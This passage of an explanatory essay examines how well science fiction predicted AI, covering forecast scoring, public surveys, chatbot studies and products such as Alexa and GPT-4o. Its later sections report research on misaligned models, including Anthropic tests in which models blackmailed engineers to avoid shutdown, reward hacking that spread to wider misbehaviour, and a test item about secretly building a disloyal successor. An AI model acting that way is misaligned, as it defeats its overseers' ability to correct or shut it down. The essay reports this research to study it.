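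To see what works, Luu turned to people he remembered as having good records, though he warns that choosing them this way could bias the comparison. In 2004, the programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about computing, mostly for the next five to ten years, and earned 4.5 points. In memos from the 1990s, Microsoft executives foresaw the web browser becoming more important than any operating system. They knew their subject in detail and criticized their own past mistakes. The economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 of his bets by waiting for somebody to make an extreme claim and betting against it. Luu points out that this method can't reveal a big change until it is almost certain, so it is a poor way to find out whether AI will transform society.

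Some of the predictions that missed their dates were only early. Kurzweil expected telephones to translate speech in the early 2000s, and in 2022 Luu thought that translation still worked poorly. SMARTmania reports that by late 2026 Apple's AirPods could translate foreign speech in the wearer's ear, though not yet from Czech. A prediction that comes true two decades after its date is still wrong, but a reader who only wanted to know what daily life would be like at some point would not have been badly misled.

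Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly about how to score the predictions. Arb put near misses and ambiguous cases in one group, and Karnofsky left that group out. Luu thinks near misses should count as wrong. If every prediction in that group counted as wrong, Asimov's score would fall from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%. Luu would also remove statements that no event could have proved wrong, which would lower the scores further. One of Asimov's "unambiguously right" predictions is a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sports less interesting. Another is that society "may well" use computers to the full to foster human creativity.

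Even so, Luu accepts that the three novelists did significantly better than the futurists on his list. The two men also scored different people. Wikipedia's futurists were largely selling a vision of the future, whereas Asimov and Clarke earned their living in other ways and were free to predict that something would not happen.

The larger disagreement is about what the record implies for current forecasts of AI. Karnofsky thinks the Big Three were mostly making casual guesses. If such guesses come true a third to a half of the time, he argues, people should take seriously the forecasts of researchers who survey experts, weigh objections and state probabilities. Luu replies that a stated probability is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it. He examines a model that Karnofsky relied on, in which the chance of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34% to 88%, depending mainly on how much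 cheaper computing becomes. In his view, the people who estimated that fall in price lacked deep knowledge of computer hardware and had almost no basis for their number.

Luu's criticism of Arb's scoring is more convincing than his criticism of the forecasts. His examples show that Arb's scores are too high, but an uncertain input justifies a wide range of possible dates rather than dismissing the possibility. The Big Three's record doesn't settle the question either way. As one of Karnofsky's readers observed, a machine that takes over scientific research would be far more dramatic than nearly anything in Arb's collection.

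### Stories marked against real AI

In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (2026), James Yu scored the stories themselves against AI as companies had built it. In November 2026, Yu listed 15 features of that AI and rated each story from 0 to 5 on how well it matched each one. The features fall into three categories. Creation covers how people make the AI, including whether it learns from data and from human feedback. Capabilities include language, creative work, research discoveries and uneven competence. Deployment covers how people get access to the AI, whether it can operate other software, who pays for it and what it changes in society.

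| Story | Creation (of 10) | Capabilities (of 10) | Deployment (of 10) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) | 6.8 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 65 |
| Ken Liu, "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) | 7.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 62 |
| Kim Stanley Robinson, *Aurora* (2015) | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 61 |
| Robert Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 61 |
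| William Hertling, *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | 6.8 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 60 |

In Chiang's novella, a company sells digital creatures that learn from the people who raise them. The company fails, the virtual world where the creatures live becomes obsolete, and their keepers look for money to move them to a new one. Chiang also considers training a useful assistant once and selling copies, a possibility that most of the films and series discussed so far leave out. But his creatures take years to grow up, and nobody trains them on an enormous collection of text.

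Heinlein did worst of the Big Three in Arb's study, yet his novel ties with Robinson's for third place here. Its computer, Mike, can help plan a revolution but can't reliably tell whether a joke is funny. A technician, Mannie, offers to sort jokes from Mike's file of more than eleven thousand into "funny once" and "funny forever", so Mike can work out the rule from the examples. A friend of Mannie's marks the same batches separately. Developers now use people's judgments to train language models in a broadly similar way. Evidently, a writer can have poor judgment about dates and technologies and still imagine one scene very well.

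*Her* ties with a story called "The Perfect Match" for the best depiction of AI as a consumer's assistant. Quartz's *The movie 'Her' imagined perfect AI companions. We built manipulative ones instead* gives the film much less credit. People do talk to chatbots and even date them, but the article argues that no company's business model would allow it to build a companion as caring as the film's Samantha. Both verdicts are reasonable, because the film was right about the interface, while the article's criticism is about the companion's relationship with its user and the interests of its owner.

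The five best-scoring stories all scored zero for research discovery. Their machines converse, write and run things, but they don't contribute to science, an ability that several of the arguments for drastic change depend on. Yu also found nothing from before 2017 that described what followed, with chatbots coming into wide use and, within a few years, agents producing new mathematical results.

These are one reader's marks, and Yu chose the 15 features knowing how AI had turned out. A story gains points for each feature it matches but loses none for its mistakes. Heinlein's Mike, for instance, becomes conscious when technicians have added enough circuits, and the only penalty is a low mark for that feature. Liu published his story in 2020, three years after researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind present language models, so it is hardly a forecast of how people would build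 them. The ranking is also sensitive to the category weights. If the three categories counted equally, Hertling would rise from fifth to second of these five, with 63, and Liu would drop to about 60.

### Successes by luck alone

Most claims that a film predicted the future are made without scoring the film's predictions. In *In 2002, Al Pacino's Only Sci-Fi Movie Predicted The Future*, Peterbencze (2026) credits *S1m0ne* with "eerie accuracy" about the use of AI in Hollywood. The film is a comedy about a director who replaces his star with a computer-generated actress. The resemblance is real, but thousands of films and novels have made guesses about technology, and journalists write about the ones that match the news.

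Luck alone can give some science fiction writers impressive records. Suppose that 1,000 authors each put ten guesses about the future into a story, that every guess has a 5% chance of coming true, and that the guesses are independent. The chance that an author gets none right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or 59.9%. The chance of getting exactly one right is 31.5%, and exactly two, 7.5%. This leaves about a 1.15% chance of three or more, which is 11 or 12 of the 1,000 authors, one of whom will probably have four.

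None of these 11 or 12 authors knows anything the others don't. If each wrote another story with ten more guesses, they would average half a success each, like everybody else. But an article that listed their three or four successes each would make them look like prophets. H. G. Wells's atomic bombs would be on any list of successful predictions, so being on it can't show whether he had foresight or luck, but he was following the physics, which is evidence of foresight.

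These lists would be unreliable even if some authors had real skill. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 authors are gifted and have a 30% chance of being right with each guess. About six of the ten will get three or more right, and so will about 11 of the other 990. An author with three or more successes therefore has roughly a one in three chance of being gifted. This is much better than the one in a hundred chance for an author picked at random, so a good record is some evidence of skill, but most of the celebrated authors would still have been lucky.

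Assuming that the predictions are independent is also generous, because writers borrow from one another. If 200 writers copy the talking computer from the same television series, their 200 correct predictions should count as one.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would choose stories without regard to whether their predictions came true. Researchers might draw 100 at random from all the novels and films of 1950–1990 in which a machine helps people at home or at work. Karnofsky followed this principle when he took the first three famous names he found, but he chose authors rather than stories and considered only their nonfiction.

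Next, somebody would turn each story into statements that can be true or false, such as "households talk to a computer" and "most adults still have the same kinds of jobs", and publish the list before scoring began. The list would need statements about society because otherwise authors would get credit for the machines they predicted but lose nothing for wrongly assuming that the rest of life would stay the same. Stories rarely give dates, so the list would also need a deadline, such as 50 years after each story was published.

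The people who score the statements should not know where they came from. The organizers could remove names and plot details and mix in statements from old government forecasts, engineers' articles and invented decoys. At least two people should score each statement separately and report how often they agree. Hiding the sources would work imperfectly, since many scorers would recognize HAL or C-3PO from a single sentence. Language models could do the scoring quickly and cheaply, but their training data includes the stories and much of what people have since written about them, so hiding the sources from them would be even harder.

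Finally, the test needs a comparison forecast, the benchmark Karnofsky was missing. Forecasters are often compared by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they stated and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Spicer considers this inappropriate for predictions like Asimov's, and stories don't normally state probabilities. Researchers could instead compare success rates on the same questions. For each statement, they would record what a simple rule, such as "nothing changes" or "the current trend continues", would have predicted at the time, along with the views of experts and skeptics of the day.

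Suppose the stories were right about 40 of 100 statements and the rule "nothing changes" was right about 55. The rule would have been the better guide overall, but if most of the stories' 40 successes were among the 45 statements the rule got wrong, the stories would still have shown people changes they were otherwise likely to miss.

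## Surveys and experiments on people and on language models

Science fiction can mislead people about AI only if they draw on it when they think about AI. Yudkowsky inferred from experiments on anchoring that they do. Other researchers have asked people what they expect from AI, varied how they described an assistant to its users, and given participants talking chatbots to use for a month. Researchers have also run experiments on language models, because the models' training text contains the same stories and may affect how the models behave.

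### What the British public had heard

Cave and Dihal took their four hopes and four fears from stories and nonfiction, which did not show how many people in the wider public knew them. *Scary Robots*, published by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, reports a survey of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about the eight ideas. The market research firm GfK ran the survey online for the BBC and weighted the answers to match the population.

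About 85% of respondents had heard of AI, and 622 of them described it as they would to a friend. Of these, 42% described computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions, and 25% described robots. The robot answers may reflect science fiction, since most AIs on screen are robots, but many of the machines in news reports about AI are robots too, and the fields of AI and robotics overlap.

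Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six of them named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because the title repeats the question. *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* got two mentions each, and *Star Wars* got one. Fiction may still have had a larger influence, because people often can't say where an impression came from. For example, the subjects who watched a wheel of fortune stop at 65 probably wouldn't have named the wheel as an influence on their estimates of African membership of the United Nations.

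Respondents then read one sentence about each of the eight ideas. For each idea, they said whether they had come across it in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it, and how likely they thought it was. They gave the last two answers on ten-point scales, and the table leaves out people who gave a score from 4 to 7.

| Idea | The claim, in brief | Had heard it | Likely | Unlikely | Excited | Concerned |
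|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | People rely too much on machines, which replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 35% | 12% | 8% | 51% |
| Ease | Computers do more everyday tasks | 53% | 48% | 5% | 29% | 13% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 30% | 16% | 7% | 45% |
| Dominance | Smarter weapons strengthen the military | 30% | 42% | 7% | 17% | 34% |
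| Alienation | People prefer AI's company to each other's | 20% | 18% | 25% | 8% | 51% |
| Immortality | Medicine lets people live forever | 19% | 19% | 28% | 25% | 21% |
| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 26% | 11% | 30% |
| Inhumanity | People become more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 30% | 8% | 38% |

The four best-known ideas were also the four that most people thought likely. Availability would produce this pattern, since familiar futures come to mind easily and so seem more likely. But journalists and friends may also talk more about futures that are likely. The survey asked about familiarity first, which may have affected the later answers.

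The top row counts against the idea that the public gets its picture of AI mainly from films. More people had heard of obsolescence than of anything else, yet none of the 35 lessons that Noessel drew from films and television was about unemployment. Some people probably heard about it from the news or at work. The wording may also have inflated the figure. Cave and colleagues acknowledge that their sentence on obsolescence mistakenly covered relationships as well as jobs, so a viewer who remembered the idle passengers in *WALL-E* could reasonably have said they had heard of it.

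Only 16% of respondents had heard the idea closest to Samantha in *Her*, that AI might become the perfect friend, although the film had been out for about five years. More people thought it unlikely than likely. Since then, growing numbers of people have turned to chatbots for company. The respondents were not necessarily wrong, because the survey described a friend who would meet "our every desire", and someone could doubt that and still expect companion chatbots to sell.

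Some respondents also had views on ownership, a subject many stories ignore. About 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. One said that "companies will go ahead regardless of what the individual thinks," and others named governments or scientists.

A one-time survey can't show what these people would have believed if they had never seen a science fiction film. To find that out, an experimenter would have to randomly choose who watches one and then question both groups, preferably some months later, when the film is no longer fresh in viewers' minds.

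### One travel assistant, several descriptions

Someone who calls an app "JARVIS for your kitchen" is telling customers how capable and friendly it will be. Psychologists have two theories about how such a description affects people's opinion of a product. Assimilation theory holds that people see what they expect to see, so high praise should raise their opinion. Contrast theory holds that they judge the gap between what they expected and what they got, so the same praise should lower their opinion.

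In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested these theories with an online travel assistant. Participants had to plan a trip from Montreal by text chat, choosing flights and a hotel. Beforehand, each of four groups read a different description of the bot, saying it was modeled after a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. A fifth group read no description.

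Five customer-service workers, rather than a bot, typed the replies. They did not know which description each participant had read, and they could answer only from a small database of flights and hotels. The researchers dropped 13 participants who suspected that a human was replying, which left 140.

Before the chat, participants rated how easy to use and how useful they expected the assistant to be, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.10 for the two capable-sounding descriptions and 2.41 for the toddler and teenager descriptions. People who had read no description gave an average of 2.99, so they expected nearly as much as those who had read a capable-sounding one. Films, advertisements and earlier bots may all have contributed to these expectations, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

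After the chat, the order reversed. The toddler and teenager groups rated the assistant at 4.02 and the professional and executive groups at 3.58. The gap was wider for willingness to keep using it, at 4.25 to 3.42. An analysis of the kinds of words in the chats found no significant differences between groups, so the description probably changed people's opinion of the assistant more than the conversation itself.

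In a second study, with 120 people and a wider range of descriptions, willingness to continue was 4.42 when the assistant was described as a toddler and 3.35 when it was described as a trained professional. Most of the benefit came from the toddler description alone, and the descriptions in between did not differ significantly. In a third study, 80 people read the descriptions without using an assistant. They were much more willing to try an assistant that sounded capable (2.95) than one that did not (1.5). A company that promises an assistant like JARVIS may therefore attract customers and then disappoint them.

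These results complicate the argument from anchoring. The professional had the best ratings before use, but fifteen minutes with the assistant reversed that. If a high starting point simply pulled later judgments upward, the professional should have stayed ahead. The results for friendliness were closer to what assimilation theory predicts, since people who expected a warm assistant were more willing to cooperate with it and talked to it for longer.

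Khadpe and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random, so they can attribute the differences to them. It is less certain that C-3PO would have the same kind of effect as their travel executive, because expectations formed by a character people have known since childhood may be harder to change than those set by one sentence on a screen. They also studied only one short task, in which the assistant nearly always succeeded. People can't try out a future in which machines do most office work as they could try the assistant, so experience can't correct expectations about society in the same way.

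### Testing the companion in *Her*

In the film *Her*, Theodore falls in love with an AI that speaks to him. If the film is a good guide, people should become more attached to a chatbot that talks in an engaging way than to one that only writes, and long personal conversations should increase attachment more than practical ones. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tested something close to this in a four-week trial, in which 981 people and chatbots exchanged more than 300,000 messages (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*).

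The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these measures, even though the conversations differed.

Participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot had consistently worse results, whichever version they used. Those who trusted it more and found it more appealing as company tended to be more dependent on it.

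The random assignment makes this a fair test of Samantha's voice, and the voice made no detectable difference. A small effect could easily have gone undetected, though, since each of the nine combinations had about 109 people if the researchers divided them equally. Four weeks is also short for a romance, and the researchers gave participants their companions, whereas most people who fall for a companion went looking for one.

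The finding on heavy use can't show cause, because participants decided for themselves how much to talk, and loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot more. The trial is least informative about people like Theodore, who was already miserable when he installed Samantha and chose to use her heavily. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so the results can't show whether the lonely grandfather would be better off with one or without.

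A longer study followed adults in four English-speaking countries for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that lonely people were more likely to seek company from chatbots and that doing so might make them lonelier over time. Repeated measurements help establish whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first, but they can't rule out a third cause, such as a divorce that leads someone to use a chatbot and later leaves them lonelier as friends drift away.

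If both directions are real, the film *Her* depicts the first accurately and the second more optimistically, since it ends with Theodore on a roof with a human friend.

### Models that learn about AI from stories

A language model starts training with no experience of being an AI and learns to continue documents, including novels, film synopses, news reports and essays about the dangers of AI. If a new document opens with an AI assistant discovering that its owners plan to switch it off, the most likely next sentence depends on what AIs did in the documents the model learned from, and in many of those the AI fights back.

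The later training that turns the model into an assistant starts from this picture of how AIs behave and may not replace all of it. The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that stories and warnings about misbehaving AI make real models more likely to misbehave, that is, to act against the intentions of the people they should be serving. The same reasoning predicts that stories about well-behaved AI would make a model behave better.

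If the hypothesis is right, an AI could resemble one in an earlier film because it copied the film. The screenwriter would then deserve little credit for foresight, as with Alexa and the Star Trek computer. But the copying might make the film a better forecast for a viewer who only wants to know how a household assistant will behave.

### Training without HAL

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis by training four models from scratch that differed mainly in what they learned about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, which is small for a commercial product. Each learned from 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web text, then from another 50 billion tokens of mostly better or longer text.

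The first model learned from ordinary text. For the second, a filter flagged documents that discussed AI or that mentioned intelligent machines such as HAL 9000 in a negative tone. These made up about 9% of the web text, and the researchers replaced them with other documents. The third and fourth models learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% extra, in which invented AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. Other language models wrote these extra documents in the style of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbooks, science fiction and plot summaries.

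The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. In one question, based on the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it faithful to the AI's own. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not those in the other 1,503, which came from textbooks.

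| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations the extra documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. The good examples also changed answers to questions that no document covered, which suggests that the model learned something general about how an AI assistant acts. The bad examples added six percentage points in familiar situations and nothing elsewhere. The ordinary text may already have contained so much about dangerous AI that another 1% made little difference.

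The experiment is strong evidence that text about AI can change a model's choices, because the researchers controlled the text and little else varied. It doesn't show how much of the effect comes from fiction, since the filter removed technical papers and journalism along with stories about AI, and the added documents mixed stories with nonfiction.

A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% for ordinary text may reflect a small model's slight preference rather than a settled inclination to deceive its makers. The researchers estimated their margins of error from eight ways of presenting each question, not from repeated training runs, so a six-point gap might be partly due to chance. Choosing between two written options is also very different from running a household for a month.

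Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between a better and a worse reply. They tested the models with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the covered situations, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had learned from good examples. The gap was 36 points before this training and 25 points after.

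After further training, the model with extra bad examples behaved better than the ordinary model, which the simple hypothesis doesn't predict. The researchers suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behavior may represent it more clearly, making it easier for later training to target. They also found that some other ways of adding such text left models worse after further training. Whether another film about killer robots does harm may therefore depend on when a model learns from it and in what form.

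Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of the initial training gave most of the benefit, and it lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

Related work suggests that models pick up whole characters as well as single habits. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to cheat on its training tasks ("reward hacking") and then began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Ordinary safety training stopped the wider misbehavior in chat, but not when the model worked as an agent. The wider misbehavior disappeared when the experimenters added documents that broke the association between reward hacking and being bad.

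The same paper reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, worries that models might behave worse once they start to see themselves as superhuman. Text about superhuman AI seems to be much darker than text about assistants, so these models might copy Skynet instead of C-3PO or the *Enterprise* computer.

### Anthropic blames science fiction

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models from several developers faced fictional workplace dilemmas. Some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, much as HAL turned on his crew when they planned to disconnect him. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, used blackmail in up to 96% of trials.

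Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a post from May 2026, considers two explanations for the misbehavior. Either the company's later training had accidentally rewarded it, or it came from the text the model was first trained on and the later training had failed to remove it. Anthropic now mostly believes the second. When the company ran a reduced version of its safety training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehavior fell only slightly and then leveled off. Nearly all the safety training at that time consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools an agent uses.

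In the longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories," a passage quoted in IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil*. In *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, the company gives a broader explanation, blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. That would include forum arguments and safety research as well as films.

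The evidence supports little more than "most likely", because Anthropic has not described training a Claude model without science fiction to see whether the blackmail disappears. It did find that adding documents about Claude's "constitution", a written account of the values it should have, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the added text did not resemble the tests. In a related check on a smaller model, versions that started out better behaved than others stayed that way through later training with rewards.

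This is useful to a developer but doesn't show what caused the problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. The figure also combines the effects of the stories and the constitution. In another experiment, Anthropic used no stories and instead trained a model on conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This worked as well on the tests as training on a set of examples 28 times larger that closely imitated the tests.

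Science fiction may also have contributed through the tests themselves. IFLScience reports a hypothesis from Anthropic's researchers that a model given a fictional name may detach from its safety training and act as if it were in a dramatic story. The dilemmas were invented, and an AI learning of its own shutdown is a familiar opening for a story. A program that continues text might then follow the usual plot. Such a model could behave well in ordinary office work, but offices also have layoffs, secrets and angry emails, and an agent that resorted to blackmail whenever a situation resembled a thriller would be hard to trust with them.

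According to the company, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on these tests. This is only moderately reassuring, because training on similar scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations very different from its training.

### What HAL should have done

A language model that has learned the story of HAL does not necessarily imitate him. In the SciFi-Benchmark, Sermanet and colleagues put a language model in the position of a fictional machine and offered it alternatives to what the machine did. For instance, the robot in *WALL-E* finds a green sprout while compacting trash on a ruined Earth. It could look after the plant, ignore it, or crush it and keep the boot it was growing in. Human raters approved of saving the plant, which is what WALL-E does in the film.

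The Google model they tested usually agreed with the raters, although its training text presumably included hundreds of misbehaving robots. This doesn't refute the self-fulfilling hypothesis, because the Google model had already gone through further training, unlike the base models in the first tests by Tice and colleagues. Stories also usually make clear that the machine did wrong, so a model can learn from *2001* both that an AI locked out an astronaut and that this was terrible. The instructions a model receives may affect which lesson shapes its answer. Agreement with the raters fell from 79.4% to 23.3% when the prompt included a hostile instruction.

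The researchers also had a model write rules for each work that would have prevented the bad decisions and allowed the good ones. They combined some of the rules into short constitutions and put these in the prompt. Agreement rose to 95.8%, and to 92.3% under the hostile instruction. Since the same model answered with and without the rules, the rules caused the improvement, at least on these few dozen questions. The constitutions also did well on a separate test based on real photographs and hospital injury reports, so their use isn't limited to science fiction scenarios.

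The experiment can't show how learning from fiction affected the model, because the researchers had no version trained without it. They also noticed that rules drawn from stories share the stories' focus on conflict. One rule, from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which robots rise up and wipe out humanity, forbids a robot to start violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense." Few people would want that exception in a kitchen robot. The researchers used a language model to look for ethical problems in such rules and amend them.

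## Products built to resemble fictional assistants

Language models learn about fictional machines from their training text. The people who design AI products know many of the same stories, and some have tried to build the assistants in them. The best-known cases are Amazon's Alexa and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both companies publicly compared their product to a particular fictional assistant, so it is possible to check which parts of the story made it into the released product.

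### Alexa and the *Enterprise* computer

Amazon began developing Alexa in 2011. In a 2016 interview that WBUR (2021) replayed, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said he had wanted Alexa to eventually become the Star Trek computer, so that people could ask it anything and have it do things for them. According to Inverse's *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos Says 'Star Trek' Inspired Alexa and Echo*, he and his friends played Star Trek as children, and he sometimes took the part of the computer.

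David Limp, who ran Amazon's devices business, gave a fuller account in Fortune's *The Exec Behind Amazon’s Alexa* (2016). Amazon already used machine learning to recommend products, and its cloud business was growing fast. The company challenged its teams to find uses for machine learning and the cloud. One team proposed a simple home speaker that would leave nearly all the computing to distant data centers and eventually do everything the ship's computer in Star Trek did. Limp expected this to take "years and years." In his account, Star Trek supplied the goal, while machine learning and cheap computing made the product possible. A company that wasn't inspired by the show might also have built a talking speaker.

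Amazon unveiled the Echo speaker on November 6, 2014 (Fortune, 2019). The team had chosen the name Alexa partly because its hard "x" helps the speaker detect when someone is addressing it, and partly as an allusion to the ancient library of Alexandria. From January 2017, customers could also call it "computer", and Fortune (2017) listed the Star Trek line "Tea, Earl Grey, hot" among the requests that would get a joke in reply. Google had codenamed its own assistant Majel, after Majel Barrett, the actress who voiced the ship's computer.

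Households mostly used the speaker for small tasks. In 2016, Limp named music, ride-hailing and controlling lights and thermostats as popular uses, and conceded that cat facts and corny jokes were popular too. Ten years later, Mint's *Amazon Alexa+ review* described the original Alexa as a voice-controlled utility for timers, reminders, music and the occasional weather update. In October 2026, Amazon's Japanese branch reported in *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* that in one year customers in Japan had played more than 520 million hours of music on Echo devices and used Alexa more than 2.6 billion times to operate things such as lights and air conditioners.

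In Axtell's count, most of what the crew say to the *Enterprise* computer also consists of short, functional orders, so Alexa resembled it in this respect. Alexa failed when people asked for more. Michele Butti, an Amazon vice president, told The Indian Express in *‘Alexa+ is more conversational’* that before the company adopted language models, it had to script every question and the right answer. Outside developers could add abilities, called skills, and had written more than 1,500 by mid-2016. But users had to know that a skill existed and ask for it by name, which Captain Picard never has to do with the ship's computer.

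Ewa Luger and Abigail Sellen studied this kind of disappointment in *Like Having a Really Bad PA* (2016), interviewing 14 users of voice assistants. The users' expectations were very different from how the systems worked. People often couldn't tell what an assistant could do, so they fell back on simple tasks. Luger and Sellen thought that jokes and playful replies made this worse by suggesting an intelligence that the rest of the product lacked.

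Fourteen interviews can't show how common the problem was, or how much of the expectation came from films. But the finding fits the later experiment by Khadpe and colleagues, in which people were happiest with a travel assistant when its description led them to expect the least. A speaker that makes Star Trek jokes about Earl Grey tea invites users to compare it with the show's computer, which can identify an unknown life form.

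### Who pays for the ship's computer

The *Enterprise* crew use their computer for free. Limp said that Amazon sold its devices at about cost and planned to take a small profit each time a customer used one to buy something, such as an audiobook. Setting a timer brought in no such profit. The Wall Street Journal, citing internal documents, reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. That business also included Kindle readers and Fire TV, so Alexa accounted for only part of the loss.

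After some cutbacks, Amazon invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and began rebuilding Alexa on language models, according to *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant*. After several delays, it announced Alexa+ in February 2025. According to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026), Alexa+ became available to all US users on February 4, 2026, more than eleven years after the first Echo.

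The new version is much closer to the one on television. Mint's reviewer no longer had to phrase requests carefully or repeat the assistant's name before each one, and he could give several household orders in one sentence. It generally understood both his nine-year-old son and his 70-year-old mother. According to Neowin, Amazon said that people with early access still made their usual everyday requests but also held longer conversations, and that overall use had more than doubled. The figure is Amazon's own, and people who sign up early for a new assistant are probably keener than most to talk to it.

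Speech also has limits that don't appear in the show. Butti pointed out that a person reading a chatbot's long answer can skip to the useful part, while a listener has to wait. Screenwriters avoid this problem by writing short answers. Amazon has partly avoided it by letting people type. Marketplace's *Amazon wants Alexa to finish your to-do list, not just research it* (2026) notes that Alexa+ also works as a text chatbot.

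By late 2026, Amazon was promoting Alexa largely as a way to shop. In May it renamed Rufus, the chatbot on its store, "Alexa for Shopping". Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026) reports that the chatbot's users spend 50% more than other customers. Amazon presents this as a success, though people who already shop a lot may be more likely to use a shopping assistant.

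The shared name also makes it hard to tell how many people talk to the household assistant. Observer's *Andy Jassy Needs Alexa to Close the Sale* (2026) reports that 350 million customers used Alexa in a year, but Modern Retail gives the same number for the shopping chatbot alone. Observer argues that Amazon has always valued Alexa less as a conversation partner than as a way to turn users into buyers. Alexa's main new feature at Amazon's hardware event in September was better help with choosing something to watch.

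Alexa+ is free for Amazon Prime members (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). Customers in Japan without Prime will pay 3,000 yen a month after an early trial period. EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust* calls the assistant Amazon's hub for advertising on connected devices. Starfleet has no reason to sell its crew anything, so the writers of *Star Trek* never had to consider whether the computer's advice served the user or its owner.

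### GPT-4o and *Her*

On May 13, 2024, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could reply aloud with very little delay, laugh, and change its tone on request. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted only the word "her".

ChatGPT offered several voices, and one of them, Sky, reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson, who plays Samantha. A week after the demonstration, Johansson said that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice the system, that she had declined, and that he had contacted her agent again two days before the launch. OpenAI stopped offering Sky but said that the voice belonged to another actress, who had used her natural speaking voice. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had hired this actress months before Altman approached Johansson and had not asked the actress for an imitation. Sky was therefore probably not a copy of Samantha, though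 Altman almost certainly wanted people to think of the film.

Users showed their attachment to GPT-4o most strongly more than a year later, when OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed the older model from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested immediately. Some had organized their work around GPT-4o, and others said they had lost a friend or a partner. Many found the new model cold. Within about a day, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying customers.

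In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could mean several hundred thousand people.

The protests show that the film was right that some adults would grieve for a commercial program, which many viewers would have doubted in 2013. They don't show how common such attachment was, since people who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to complain. The film is less accurate about the arrangements around the romance.

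In *Her*, Theodore buys Samantha from a company that then plays almost no part in the story. OpenAI, by contrast, ran GPT-4o on its own computers and sold subscribers access by the month. Customers could save their old conversations, but they never received a copy of the model.

In *Her*, Samantha and the other operating systems choose to leave, and she says goodbye. GPT-4o, by contrast, became unavailable because OpenAI's managers decided to withdraw it. The first withdrawal was harsher than Samantha's departure in one way, since it came without warning, but people can put pressure on a company. GPT-4o's users got it back for six months by complaining, whereas Theodore has nobody to complain to. Amazon made a similar decision more quietly when it switched customers to Alexa+ by default. The family considering a companion chatbot for a lonely grandfather should therefore ask the company about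 the chatbot's future.

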